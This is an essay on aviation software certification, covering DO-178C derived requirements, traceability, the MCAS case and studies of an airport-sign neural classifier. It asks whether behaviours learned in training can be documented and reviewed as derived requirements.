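# Can the learned behaviours of AI models be treated as derived requirements?

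## Requirements, traceability and what training changes

A requirement states what a system, or a part of it, must do, so that someone can check the result against it. Engineers who build aircraft software write the requirements before the code, and they keep records that link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. In machine learning, however, developers choose data and a training method, and much of the behaviour that training produces matches no statement that anyone wrote beforehand.

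In aviation, a *derived requirement* is one that comes from an engineer's design choice rather than from a higher-level document. Developers must write it down, give a reason for it and send it to the people who assess the aircraft's safety. Training a network on certain data is also a design choice, and the network's behaviours follow from it, which raises the question of whether those behaviours could go through the same procedure. Few authors have put the question in these words, though much of the work on certifying neural networks and testing language models is relevant to it.

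### From aircraft function to line of code

Engineers design an aircraft's electronics from the top down. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) divide the design into three levels: aircraft functions, such as navigation; the systems and subsystems that carry out those functions; and the individual software or hardware items inside them. For the software items, regulators accept the DO-178C standard, which the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011.

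A software item has two further levels of requirements. *High-level requirements* state what the software must do, as seen from outside. *Low-level requirements* give the detail a programmer needs. A 2009 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report on requirements practice quotes the standard's previous edition, which defines low-level requirements as those from which "source code can be directly implemented without further information".

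The FAA's *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (2009) uses the example of a thermostat that must keep the air in an incubator for premature infants within a temperature range set by a nurse. A high-level requirement for its software might be to turn the heat source on when the measured temperature falls below the lower limit. A low-level requirement would specify the stored value, the limit to compare it with and the output to switch. A programmer turns that into a line or two of code, and a tester enters a temperature just under the limit and checks that the heat comes on.

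The handbook gives the usual advice that requirements should state what a system will do and leave open how. But it accepts that for large systems, nobody can write the detailed requirements without knowing the design. Teams write high-level requirements, complete the next level of design, and only then write requirements for each component. A detailed requirement therefore depends both on its *parent requirement*, the higher-level one it follows from, and on the design decisions made in between.

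*Traceability* means recorded links, in both directions, between requirements, design, code and tests. A reviewer should be able to trace each requirement down to the code that implements it and a test that checks it, and trace any line of code back up to the requirement that justifies it. Code that traces to no system or software requirement is *extraneous code*, and the upward links help expose it. Testers can also find it by running the tests they wrote from the requirements and recording which parts of the code never execute. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that an unexecuted part points to a gap in the requirements or the tests, or to unintended functionality.

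### Safety assessment and assurance levels

This record-keeping can show that software meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are safe. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, laid out the argument implicit in DO-178C step by step and found that it depends on the system requirements and a separate safety process, both of which come from outside the software. If the requirements don't address a hazard, software can satisfy every one of them and still contribute to an accident.

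That separate process is the *safety assessment*. Assessors identify failure conditions, rank them by severity, and use the ranking to set how much rigour each component needs. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for manufacturers, defines a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people, whether the cause is a broken part or a mistake in development. Its five classes of severity correspond to the five *assurance levels* of DO-178C:

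| Assurance level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 69 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 26 |
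| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | 0 |

Software fails because of mistakes in the requirements, design or code, not because it wears out, so the levels set how much care goes into development. The objectives are there to catch those mistakes. The big step is from level D, where the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements, to level C.

The level depends on how a technology is used, so the same technology can fall under several levels. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a forward-facing camera feeds images to a neural network, which locates and classifies the signs on an airport's surface. If the output only informs pilots who keep watching for themselves, a failure is minor and level D suffices. If the output can trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking when the aircraft is about to cross a holding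 position without clearance, the level is C. If the output guides an aircraft that taxis itself, the level is B or A, depending on the aircraft's category.

### What training changes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of numbers, the weights. Nobody types the weights in. A training algorithm runs the network on images that people have labelled, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Write $w$ for the weights, $f(x, w)$ for the network's output on an image $x$, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for a measure of error. Over $n$ training images the algorithm looks for

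$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i, w),\, y_i\big)$$

or for something close to it. The developers then freeze the weights and install the network. Whatever they wanted from the classifier had to enter through the labelled images, the measure of error and the choice of network. The sum also runs only over the $n$ images supplied. On any other image, the output is whatever the resulting weights happen to produce.

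Traceability records do not extend to a network's learned behaviour. The code that a programmer writes for the network multiplies and adds in a fixed order, and much the same code would recognise handwriting if it were given other weights. Dmitriev and colleagues assume that no one can in practice match particular weights to particular functions, and they conclude that a trained network cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. Measuring which code the tests execute does not solve the problem. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one randomly picked input exercised 100 per cent of a network's code, so this check, which is meant to expose unintended functionality, passes whatever the weights contain. In a research plan on certifying AI for US airspace, the FAA similarly describes low-level traceability as "not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies".

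Vidot and colleagues think developers could not write the missing low-level requirements before training. Nobody can define, in text or in a formal model, every way a runway may look through a given sensor in every weather and light. Teams instead collect millions of images and hope the data will supply what the written requirements leave out. Machine learning is most attractive where detailed requirements can't be written, so the gap in the records results from the method and is hard to blame on careless paperwork.

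Developers can still write requirements for the data. For the sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues listed three airports (San Francisco, Boston Logan and San Diego), four kinds of weather, four times of day, distances from 10 to 16 metres, and ranges for the camera's height and sideways offset. Such a list describes much of the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. It specifies when and where the network must recognise signs, but not which image features the network may depend on.

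The project's images came from flight simulators. Suppose the simulator drew holding-position signs with slightly sharper edges than other signs, and training produced weights that respond to that sharpness. The classifier would do well on simulator images but might fail on a real, weathered sign. Sharp edges would not appear in any requirement, line of code or rule about the data.

The gap is wider for a language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on that objective. Users could then put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, and the model would often translate a fourth. This is called few-shot prompting, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The training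 objective contained no term for translation or for picking up a task from examples.

The classifier's training target (name this sign) is close to the function the aircraft needs, but it doesn't specify how the network should identify signs or what it should do with unfamiliar images. GPT-3's training objective left out nearly everything a user would want. Developers of later models add training on examples of good conduct, and some publish a *behaviour specification*, a written account of how the model should behave. This is the closest thing a language model has to high-level requirements, but no lower-level requirements connect it to the weights.

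Both examples assume that the weights stay fixed in use. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. A written record of behaviours makes sense for learned AI, although even a static language model needs a new record whenever its developer releases new weights. For learning AI, the record could be out of date by the next flight.

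### Learned, emergent and unintended behaviour

A *learned behaviour* is a regularity in a trained model's outputs that results from training and that no developer wrote. Examples include the classifier's correct naming of signs in fog, its hypothetical dependence on sharp edges, and GPT-3's few-shot translation. *Large Language Models and Emergence* contrasts language models with a pocket calculator, in which engineers chose and built each method for doing arithmetic. A language model that can add learned to do so in training, and nobody can point to the design decision behind its method.

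An *emergent behaviour* is a learned behaviour that the developers neither specified nor expected. This sense is the one that matters for a safety record, and it is narrower than much ordinary usage. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that some writers use "emergent" for every capability that develops implicitly during pre-training. That usage is close to "learned" as defined above, and it would group the classifier's welcome behaviours with its unwelcome surprises.

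Research on language models most often defines emergence in terms of scale. *Emergence* (2025) credits this definition to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Size here mainly means computation, number of weights and amount of training data. The ability to do a task through few-shot prompting counts as emergent if models perform at chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that this definition describes the shape of a graph and ignores the mechanism inside the model. It points out that if developers had only ever built large models, they could not have called any ability emergent, because they would have had no small models for comparison.

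The objection has force, and there is a simpler difficulty for safety purposes, which is that whether a behaviour emerges with scale doesn't determine whether it is unexpected. A developer who trains a large language model today expects few-shot prompting to work, although the ability is still emergent by the scale definition. The classifier's sharp edges were a surprise, but they occurred in a small network and have nothing to do with size.

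Systems engineers use "emergent" differently, for a property that appears only when parts interact. In its circular, the FAA does not call such effects emergent, but it asks developers of highly integrated systems to look for errors that come from integration and interaction. For example, the classifier might read a holding-position sign correctly and the automatic brakes might respond as designed, but if the sign belongs to a neighbouring taxiway, the aircraft could stop in the path of the aircraft behind it. Each part would have met its own requirements. Training may not have contributed to the hazard, which could also arise with software that people wrote line by line.

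*Unintended behaviour* is harder to define, because it depends on whose intention counts and how fully anyone has stated it. Vidot and colleagues give no formal definition. They describe unexpected behaviour that the learning phase may introduce and that the usual development activities can neither measure nor prevent. Among its causes they name poor data, such as mislabelled images, and an inadequate learning process. This description conflates unexpected behaviour with unintended behaviour. Developers may fully expect a classifier to miss more signs in fog, even though they don't intend it to. A language model may also surprise its developers with a skill they are glad to have.

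### The question in three parts

Engineers normally choose a derived requirement and write it down before implementing it in code, but a learned behaviour exists only after training, and somebody then has to find it. The three steps of the aviation procedure therefore become three separate questions.

One question is whether developers can capture learned behaviours as requirements. It is unclear whether the developers of the sign classifier could discover its dependence on sharp edges and state it precisely enough for a tester to check. It is also unclear what a list of such behaviours would look like for a language model, whose users can type anything.

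Tracing requires linking the stated behaviour back to the images or text that produced it, to the weights that implement it, and forward to the tests that check it. If the weights stay opaque, somebody has to decide whether links to data and tests alone are enough.

In the review that follows, an assessor who learns of the sharp edges can ask whether a weathered sign might cause the aircraft to cross a holding position, and how severe that would be at level D or at level A. A general-purpose language model has no surrounding aircraft and no settled list of failure conditions, so its assessor would first have to work out what the behaviour could harm.

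## How standards handle derived requirements

As requirements are refined from aircraft functions down to code, an engineer sometimes has to decide something that the higher-level documents left open. The result is called a derived requirement, even though it is not derived from the level above.

### A filter that adds a delay

Suppose a sensor measures an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, 50 times a second. If the angle grows too large the wing stalls, which means it loses much of its lift. The sensor is noisy, and a system requirement asks for a steady number on the pilots' display. A software engineer decides to show the average of the last ten samples. Write $x_k$ for the latest sample and $y_k$ for the displayed value:

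$$y_k = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=0}^{9} x_{k-i}$$

This gives the pilots their steady number. If the errors in the samples are independent, the error in the average is about a third as large ($1/\sqrt{10}$). But the average is also late. Samples arrive 20 milliseconds (ms) apart, so the ten in the sum are between 0 and 180 ms old, and their average age is

$$\frac{0+1+\dots+9}{10}\times 20\ \text{ms} = 4.5\times 20\ \text{ms} = 90\ \text{ms}$$

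When the angle rises at a steady rate, the display shows the angle from 90 ms earlier. At 10 degrees a second, the displayed angle is 0.9 degrees too low.

That hardly matters on a display. But suppose another team takes the angle of attack for the stall warning from the same output, because the signal is clean and already available. A warning set for 14 degrees now sounds when the wing is at 14.9. Whether that is acceptable depends on the angle at which the wing stalls and how quickly a pilot can react, and the engineer who chose the filter probably knows neither.

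The same choice fixed several other behaviours. After a sudden jump in the angle, the output takes 180 ms to reach the new value. One outlier affects ten outputs in a row. An oscillation at exactly 5 Hz disappears from the output, because ten samples span one full cycle of it. Just after power-up there aren't yet ten samples to average, so somebody must decide what the software should output until there are. Nobody asked for these behaviours, and the engineer may have thought about only one or two of them.

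### From design choice to tested code

The engineer begins by stating the requirement, which could be written as "the software shall output the mean of the ten most recent samples" or as "the output shall lag a steadily changing input by 90 ms". A programmer needs the first version, and someone outside the software team needs the second because few readers will work out the delay for themselves. *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, a set of slides summarising DO-178C, lists the qualities expected of such records, including wording that permits only one interpretation and content that a person or a tool can check for correctness. Both versions have these two qualities, so a requirement can have them without mentioning the troublesome delay.

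Next the engineer gives a reason for the requirement: sensor noise makes the display flicker, and ten samples bring the flicker within limits. According to Pothon's guide to the revision, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012), the explicit demand for a reason was new in DO-178C. The extract from DO-178B in Johnson's *Software Development* asks for a list of derived requirements, but for a rationale only where a design decision traces to a safety-related system requirement, so a filter chosen to steady a display might not have needed one.

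An assessor who knows that the signal is averaged for the display can suggest leaving the display as it is and giving the stall warning the raw signal. Without that reason, the assessor can only accept or reject the delay, which might be essential to something else.

DO-178C is a little less strict about the reason for a derived requirement than about sending the requirement to the system processes and the safety assessment. Sending it is part of an objective, which a developer must meet. Pothon places the new wording about reasons in the description of activities, which are ways of meeting objectives. Holloway and Graydon point out that developers may propose other activities if the certification authority agrees.

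So the engineer sends the filter requirement to both the systems engineers, who know that the stall warning reads the same signal, and the safety assessors, who know what a late stall warning could do. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, calls the addition of the system processes a small wording change, but tells reviewers to look for evidence of the handover. Pothon adds that the duty covers derived requirements from every stage of software development, including detailed design, where a filter like this one would usually appear.

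The system side must then respond to the software team. Under DO-178B, much of the communication between the two sides was implicit, and the FAA concedes that this left the duty open to interpretation. DO-178C lists evidence of the system side's review among the information returned to the software team, and the FAA tells its engineers to look for explicit feedback on derived requirements.

The assessors could respond to the filter's delay in several ways. They might accept it because the wing has margin to spare. They might ask for an average of four samples, which cuts the delay to 30 ms but reduces the noise only by half. Or they might add a system requirement that no more than 40 ms may pass between sensor and warning, which would give the filter a parent requirement that did not exist when the engineer designed it. Holloway and Graydon note that the safety process can also change the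 software's assurance level. Software that only informed the pilots may need more rigour once a stall warning depends on it.

After that, programmers write code that traces to the derived requirement and testers write tests from it, as they would for any other requirement. One test could feed in an angle that rises at a known rate and measure the lag. If someone later lengthens the average to 16 samples, the delay grows to 150 ms and the exchange starts again. According to the FAA's guide, developers must assess how a software change affects system requirements, report that effect to the system side and consider the response.

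At level D, derived high-level requirements still go to the safety assessment, but DO-178C dropped the objectives for low-level requirements, derived low-level requirements and source code. Pothon explains that the main benefit is easier use of off-the-shelf software, whose vendors often don't supply design data. An off-the-shelf component at level D may therefore contain a ten-sample average that no certification document mentions. The committee evidently thought this acceptable where a failure could have only minor effects.

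### Why "untraceable" is only half right

Derived requirements have never been quite the same as requirements that don't trace to anything, though engineers often describe them that way. DO-178C's definition moved further from that description.

While DO-178B was in force, the FAA surveyed engineers who used it, and 29 of their comments asked for clearer terms and guidance. The most common request was to explain how system requirements, high-level requirements, low-level requirements and design relate to one another. Engineers who disagree about where one level ends and the next begins will also disagree about which requirements lack a parent.

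DO-178B defined derived requirements as additional requirements, produced during software development, that may not trace directly to a higher-level one. DO-178C's definition also covers requirements that specify behaviour beyond what the higher levels specify. The filter, for example, traces to the requirement for a steady display, so an engineer using DO-178B's wording could leave it off the list of derived requirements. Under DO-178C, that link isn't enough to exclude the filter, because it also introduces a delay that the display requirement doesn't specify.

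Pothon plays down the change. He argues that the word "may" in the old definition already allowed a traceable requirement to count as derived, so the revision shifted the emphasis from links to content. That is a fair reading of the text, but the FAA rates both the change and its effect on reviews as moderate in its guide, and tells its engineers to check that applicants use the term correctly. In any case, the judgement has become harder. A missing link is easy to spot in a database, but somebody has to read and compare both requirements to see that a linked requirement goes beyond its parent. Pothon acknowledges that applying the concept well takes an experienced and mature team.

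One way to support that judgement is to add comments to the links. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014), Romanski, who runs a software verification company, describes adding a commentary wherever the relation between two levels of requirement isn't obvious. His company reviews and version-controls these commentaries as it does the requirements. For the filter, the commentary would have to explain how averaging produces a steady display, which could prompt someone to ask what else averaging does.

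When a derived requirement has no parent, teams record a reason for it instead. *SWE-052*, NASA's guidance on software traceability, tells teams to justify any requirement that doesn't trace directly to a higher one. In its example, a design splits software into several items that must exchange data. The items need interface requirements, though no system requirement mentions those interfaces. The team can link these requirements to the design decision that made them necessary.

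Developers must still link a derived requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. DO-178C made the records of these links, which it calls trace data, a separate item that developers must produce. A derived requirement can lack only the link up to a higher-level requirement, and a written reason takes the place of that link.

### Code without a requirement

Reviewers also sometimes find code that can't be traced to any requirement. DO-178C distinguishes three terms here that engineers easily confuse.

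| Term | Why the code exists | Can it run? | What developers do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous code | By mistake; it traces to no requirement | Perhaps | Remove it |
| Dead code, a kind of extraneous code | By mistake; it traces to no requirement | No | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | On purpose; it traces to a requirement | Not in the present configuration, or not in any | Keep it, and stop it from running by accident |

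If the angle-of-attack software contains a routine for an older sensor, and nothing calls that routine, it is dead code. A forgotten debugging instruction that still runs and slightly alters the output is extraneous code but not dead code. A routine for a different sensor, which the manufacturer fits to another model of the same aircraft, is deactivated code because somebody asked for it, but it should stay off on this model.

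DO-178B had no term for code that was left in by mistake and can still run. Pothon explains that "extraneous code" extended the older idea of dead code to any code that results from an error, whether or not it can execute. Developers must still remove it. They may leave it in the source files only if they can show that it is absent from the program loaded into the aircraft and have procedures to keep it out of later releases.

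Deactivated code gets more lenient treatment because it is intentional. Some developers working under DO-178B had assured only the mechanism that kept such code switched off. According to the FAA, DO-178C makes clear that the code itself must also comply. Pothon notes, however, that developers may be able to justify a lower assurance level or less verification for code that will never run in any configuration.

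Whether code implements a derived requirement or is extraneous depends mainly on whether someone documented and explained it for review, and little on what the code does. Two aircraft could have identical ten-sample filters that delay the stall warning by the same amount. If an engineer on the first documented the filter, explained it and sent it for review, it implements a derived requirement, and an assessor had the chance to object to it. If the filter on the second was left over from a prototype and nobody noticed, it is extraneous code that no assessor had the chance to question.

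### How testing can correct a requirement

Coverage analysis, which records the code that the tests execute, is the usual way to find the second kind of filter, or at least code like it. Unexecuted code doesn't always mean a gap in the requirements or the tests. Romanski told Electronic Design that someone may have added it during implementation, for instance to check for bad inputs, or that the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may have inserted it.

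Suppose the tests give the filter ten samples and check the mean. The coverage record shows that one branch never ran. When the sensor marks a sample invalid, that branch makes the software ignore it and keep showing the last good value. The programmer added the branch as a precaution without telling anyone.

DO-178C counts only requirements-based tests towards coverage, so testers can't close the gap just by feeding in an invalid sample and confirming that the output freezes. Romanski objects that this shortcut "risks testing what the code does rather than checking what it's supposed to do". Until somebody states what should happen to an invalid sample, testers can't judge whether freezing the output is correct.

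The team therefore has to decide whether it wants the behaviour. NASA calls elements without a source "orphans" and has the project team and assurance staff discuss whether each one is necessary. If it is, they add the missing requirement. NASA also warns against "gold plating", which means adding functions that nobody needs. For the filter, the team might write "when a sample is invalid, the software shall hold the last valid output", give the reason and send the requirement for review.

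An assessor would probably object that if the sensor fails while the angle is rising, the frozen value could stay below 14 degrees permanently and the stall warning would never sound. The corrected requirement might let the software hold a value for at most three samples before declaring the signal failed. The testers write a test for that, the programmer changes the code, and the coverage gap closes. The gap has led to a better requirement than the programmer's precaution. Writing the requirement after the code is awkward, though, because it may only describe what the code already does.

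Coverage analysis can miss behaviour that has no lines of code of its own, and this limitation matters more for learned behaviour. The analysis revealed how the filter handles invalid samples because separate lines implement that handling. The 90 ms delay follows from the averaging as a whole, and the first test executes every instruction that produces it, so a complete coverage record would give no hint that the delay exists. Someone has to work it out from the design, measure it, or notice in a flight test that the warning comes late. In this respect the filter resembles the neural networks in which a single input exercised all the code.

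When testing reveals a problem that the team decides not to fix yet, they record it in an open problem report, with a justification and a description of any effect on safety.

### Other standards, other meanings

DO-178C covers only software, and related standards use "derived" in ways that overlap without matching.

ARP4754B is the guideline for developing whole aircraft and their systems, the level to which software teams pass their derived requirements. Systems engineers also produce derived requirements. If they give a display a separate power supply, the requirements for that supply exist only because of their decision, and engineers then consider its possible failure in the safety assessment. The guideline provides a framework but no standard method for managing derived requirements, so practice varies between companies. In July 2026 SAE International, which publishes the guideline,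 issued the *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), 42 pages of non-binding advice on points that users might find unclear.

DO-254 is the counterpart for electronic hardware. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) describes a derived hardware requirement as either a consequence of a design constraint or an interpretation of a system requirement. The second part of that description is broad, because almost any detailed requirement interprets the one above it. As with software, the hardware team feeds derived requirements back to the appropriate process. If a chip did the averaging, the hardware team would have to report the same delay.

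ISO 26262 also recognises derived requirements but concentrates on those related to safety, and developers can manage the rest outside its life cycle. The 2018 evaluation warns that handling the two groups differently could cause misunderstandings and that separating them may not be practical. The filter's author, for example, would classify it as a matter of display quality, and only someone who knew about the stall warning would call it a safety matter. In aviation, derived requirements go to the safety assessors without this early sorting. The assessors decide which ones matter, so they must read a great many harmless ones.

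DO-330, the standard for software tools such as programs that generate or check aircraft code, takes a third approach. In Holloway and Graydon's account, tool developers justify their derived requirements and check them against the tool's own operational requirements within one process. There is no separate safety assessment to consult, because the tool doesn't run on the aircraft. The reviewer therefore asks whether a derived requirement interferes with the tool's intended function, which is a narrower question than whether it could harm anyone.

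In British defence work under Defence Standard 00-56, a "derived safety requirement" is typically one that comes out of the safety analysis. Assessors identify a hazard, such as a late stall warning, and derive a requirement to control it, such as a limit of 40 ms between sensor and warning, which the design then has to meet. Under DO-178C this would be an ordinary system requirement and could serve as the filter's parent. Two engineers could therefore agree that a project has "handled its derived requirements" while one means that the designers reported their choices to the assessors and the other means that the designers received the assessors' requirements. The difference isn't simply between military and civil usage, since guidance from Australia's defence aviation safety authority, DASA, refers to requirements "derived from design decisions", as civil aviation does.

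### What DO-178C leaves to the safety process

The steps up to the handover are in a sense clerical. A team can record the delay, give an honest reason, send it off and receive a signature without anyone having established that the delay is safe. The assessors have to determine whether it is.

Holloway and Graydon extracted an argument from DO-178C that makes this dependence precise. Its main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety, but its premises are all about correctness. At level D, for instance, the two premises are that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements.

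Software that meets its requirements is not necessarily safe. Holloway and Graydon find that under DO-178C meeting the requirements does imply safety, provided that the safety process receives the derived requirements and responds to them. If the requirements eventually include everything needed for safety, then meeting them is enough. Passing on the derived requirements keeps the set complete while engineers continue to make design choices. Without this step, the argument proves only that the software does what its developers wrote down. Holloway and Graydon remark that this dependence is so hard to see in the text of the standard that some of its critics seem unaware of it.

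The same outside process chooses the assurance level. If assessors assign level D to software whose failure could be catastrophic, developers can meet every level D objective and still miss errors that the work for level A would probably have caught. Holloway and Graydon also doubt that DO-178C alone would serve industries in which software developers write their own requirements, because nobody outside the team would have established that those requirements were good. They ask whether the two processes can remain separate as software takes over more functions and gains more connections with the rest of the system.

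They kept strictly to the standard's wording, and for many objectives they found no stated reason why meeting them should be enough. The argument they recovered is therefore a faithful account of what DO-178C assumes, but it does not show how often those assumptions hold in real projects.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented failure of such an assumption involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

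MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed unsatisfactory handling near the stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was now enough to trigger it, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected the first movement.

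Boeing made these decisions at system level, above the software. But like the filter, they have a parent requirement that accounts for only part of the behaviour they specify. Certification rules required acceptable handling near the stall, but they did not require 2.5 degrees of movement, repeated activation or reliance on one sensor.

The official inquiries show that the increase in MCAS's authority was only partly reflected in the safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators that the FAA convened, reported in 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as the function changed. It also found that MCAS was never evaluated as one complete function in the certification documents. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing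 the increase. FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

The assessment also had weaknesses that updating the number would not have fixed. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", the middle of five severity classes. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind this rating moved the stabiliser but left out the faulty sensor reading that might cause the movement, so the pilots didn't have to cope with the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that the same reading would set off. A 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee described a simulator session from 2012, when the function still had its smaller authority. In that session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation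 and judged the outcome catastrophic.

Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after false readings from one angle-of-attack sensor on each aircraft repeatedly triggered MCAS. The software had done what its requirements specified. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed those requirements so that MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

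## The case for treating a trained model as derived requirements

Boeing's engineers decided how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, so they could report it. The developers of a neural network have to discover what training has produced before they can report it. The derived-requirements procedure should arguably still apply to them, because it requires only a behaviour that someone can write down, justify and review, however that behaviour arose.

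Nobody has made this argument in full. Its parts come from a survey by Airbus and university researchers, a series of studies of the airport sign classifier, an essay on software engineering, and draft European guidance. The claim that learned behaviours can be derived requirements goes further than any of these, and one of the classifier studies comes close to contradicting it.

### Requirements that come from behaviour

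According to a survey by Vidot and colleagues, the requirements for an item of ordinary aircraft software have two origins. Some express the intent of the system that will use the item. Others come from the item's "own behavior", and Vidot and colleagues call these "emerging functions". They then explain why machine learning makes it hard to capture requirements completely, so they do not offer emerging functions as a category for learned behaviour.

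Still, the second origin describes the ten-sample filter rather well. The 90 ms delay came from the engineer's choice to average, and somebody had to work out that delay afterwards to record it in a requirement.

Training a network resembles this on a much larger scale, because many behaviours follow from a few choices. A line of arithmetic gives the filter's delay, but nobody can calculate from the training set-up that a classifier will depend on sharp edges, so that dependence is harder to find. Once found, it is the same kind of thing as the delay. A tester who measured the delay without knowing the formula would write the same requirement as the engineer who calculated it.

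### The trained model as low-level requirements

Dmitriev and colleagues' proposal for level D fits a trained network into the existing standard by keeping training outside the software process. Systems engineers write the textual requirements, collect the data and train the network. They then hand the frozen network to the software team, which writes code that performs its arithmetic. Testers check the resulting program against the textual requirements.

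The idea comes from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development. An engineer designing an autopilot may draw the control law as a diagram of sums, gains and filters, which a programmer or a code generator then turns into code. In one of DO-331's examples, such a diagram is developed at the system level and serves as the low-level requirements. The written requirements on which the diagram is based then count as both system requirements and high-level software requirements.

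Dmitriev and colleagues replace the diagram with the trained network. The network fits the definition of low-level requirements because a programmer can implement a list of simple arithmetic operations with little further information. Developers might have to add some text, for instance to specify the library that multiplies matrices.

Under this arrangement, the missing links between weights and functions are a gap in the low-level requirements, for which level D has no objectives. The team still has to trace and test its textual requirements, which it can do in the usual way. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a level D network can meet every applicable objective in DO-178C and in the hardware and system standards.

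So the gap does no harm to compliance. It also does little harm to safety, because at level D pilots can see the sign for themselves and a wrong answer has only minor effects. Neither conclusion depends on knowing what the network has learned.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel then tried the workflow on the sign classifier. They required the network to process an image within 100 ms, find at least three signs in one image and detect signs with an average precision above 95 per cent. Their data were 500 images of four airports generated in a flight simulator and about 50 real frames from sources such as cockpit videos on YouTube. Average precision on the combined test images exceeded 99 per cent.

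In this study, the team also treated the training images as requirements, and colleagues reviewed them for accuracy and consistency as they would review a text. When early tests gave disappointing results, the team examined each failure. It found that some conditions had too few images, and that errors in the simulator set-up had put the boxes marking signs slightly out of place. The team corrected the data and trained the model again. Since it regarded the images as requirements, it had responded to failed tests by correcting the requirements.

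This gives three levels, with text and images at the top, the network below them and the code at the bottom. DO-178C counts a requirement as derived if it specifies behaviour beyond what the higher levels specify, and the network does this on an enormous scale. Its input is an image of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each of which can usually take 256 values. The number of possible images is therefore

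$$256^{128 \times 128 \times 3} = 256^{49152} \approx 10^{118370}$$

The network determines an output for every possible image. The training images specify the right answer for a few hundred, and the text covers others through phrases such as "normal lighting conditions". When the network correctly names a sign it has never processed before, that output traces to the text. If the network depends on sharp edges, that behaviour goes beyond anything in the text or the images, so it would be derived under DO-178C's definition.

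Dmitriev and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They label all the classifier's requirements as derived, but only because the classifier is not part of an aircraft project and its requirements have no parent requirements.

### What level C added

At level C, the objectives for low-level requirements apply, including one to identify derived low-level requirements and send them to the safety assessment. In their later study of the classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues call it "practically infeasible" to identify such requirements directly for a neural network, because nobody can trace the weights to functions. They justify the objective through the system's architecture instead.

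They added a second network that does the same job, and required the two to differ in design, programming language and hardware and to come from different developers. The first network has a 19-layer core and learned from images made in the FlightGear simulator. The second has a 50-layer core and learned from images from another simulator, X-Plane.

A safety monitor, which is ordinary software, compares the outputs. If the networks disagree about the class of a sign, the monitor marks the output as invalid. It does the same if the boxes they draw around the sign, $A$ and $B$, overlap too little. The measure of overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

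$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

The team set the minimum at 0.32 so that the system would give a valid output more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a loose check. If both networks draw a box 40 pixels wide and 10 high, but one box is 20 pixels to the right of the other, the boxes share 200 square pixels and together cover 600. That gives 0.33, so the monitor accepts two answers that are half a sign's width apart.

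Because each network guards against the other's failures, the team argues that each needs only level D while the whole system reaches level C. It analysed 23 objectives that level C adds, meeting 14 directly, covering four by testing the networks rather than the finished code, and justifying five by the architecture. Those five include the objective for derived requirements and the objective for tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones.

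The two-network design is sensible engineering, but it replaces the review of derived requirements. Assessors learn that the two networks usually agree, but not what either one does. This is awkward for the view that a trained model can be treated as derived requirements, because the team that did most to treat a network as low-level requirements gave up on finding the derived ones.

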